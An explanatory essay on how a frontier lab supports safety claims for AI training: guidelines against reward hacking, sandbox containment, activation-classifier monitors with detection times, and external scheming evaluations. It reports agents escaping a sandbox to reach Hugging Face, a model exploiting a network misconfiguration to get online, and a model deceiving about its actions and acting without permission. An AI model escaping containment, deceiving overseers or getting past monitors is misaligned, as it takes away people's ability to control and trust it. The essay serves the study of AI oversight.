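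The guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* advise developers to check that their training data doesn't reward cheating, and to penalise models that exploit the training environment. Developers should also have recent models attack the sandboxes to find gaps, store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and run live monitoring that can pause training automatically. None of these measures requires anyone to explain how the model works. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't justify releasing a model to the public.

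The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is that they rely on lists, which can cover every known problem and still omit the one that matters.

By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies heavily on security and sandboxing because it can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm during research. It trains its leading models with no live access to the internet and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Much of the safety argument at this stage is therefore about containment, and is meant to hold even if the model is misaligned.

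The monitoring uses internal evidence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that classifiers inspect the model's activations at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The investigators examine the model's actions, any available reasoning, and the sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computation it covers.

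OpenAI later replayed the recorded Hugging Face incident with the new safeguards in place. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. Because OpenAI had expanded the system after that incident, detecting it in a replay is only a modest achievement. A better test came in September, when a model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet and the system flagged it within 15 minutes.

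These results are for the whole chain of monitors, so they don't show how much the activations contributed. The classifiers also don't come close to explaining a mechanism. They rely on associations between patterns of activation and kinds of behaviour, which is the bottom rung of the ladder that Joshi and colleagues use. Such associations can be enough to flag possible problems if investigators check what is flagged, but the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a model is safe.

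OpenAI's conclusions about the models themselves rest mostly on behaviour. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The alignment tests OpenAI lists from the system cards (safety reports published with its models) for the newer GPT-6.2 models check whether a model bypasses restrictions, misleads users, takes improper actions, carries out unauthorised requests from other agents, or breaks the company's rules for its behaviour.

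| Conclusion | Main evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra is not fit for release | Tests showing deception and unauthorised steps | Behaviour |
| How well GPT-6.2 avoids known kinds of misconduct | Alignment tests in the system cards | Behaviour |
| Models in training can't reach the internet | Design of the sandboxes and networks, and attempts to escape | The surrounding system, and behaviour |
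| A training run may be going wrong | Activation classifiers, then a review of reasoning and actions | Internal, then behaviour |

The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is the best supported of these, because it required only evidence that the model had faults. Calling GPT-6.2 safe based on its tests would be open to Dijkstra's objection that testing can't show the absence of faults, and OpenAI doesn't claim that the tests are exhaustive. Google DeepMind also relies heavily on behavioural evidence. Business Standard reports that it combines automated tests with attempts by specialists to get round the safeguards.

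Outside assessors may add more internal evidence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators working inside a company try to verify or falsify its specific safety claims. Apollo, which tests models for scheming, lists four such claims in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026): training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, strong tests reveal no tendency to do so, the model never attempted it during internal use, and monitors would detect reasoning about it. An assessor can examine all four without a full account of the model's mechanism, although the last depends on the model's reasoning remaining readable.

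In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo and three other assessors. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, will analyse the models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect what readers can assess, but readers may still have to take some of its conclusions on trust.
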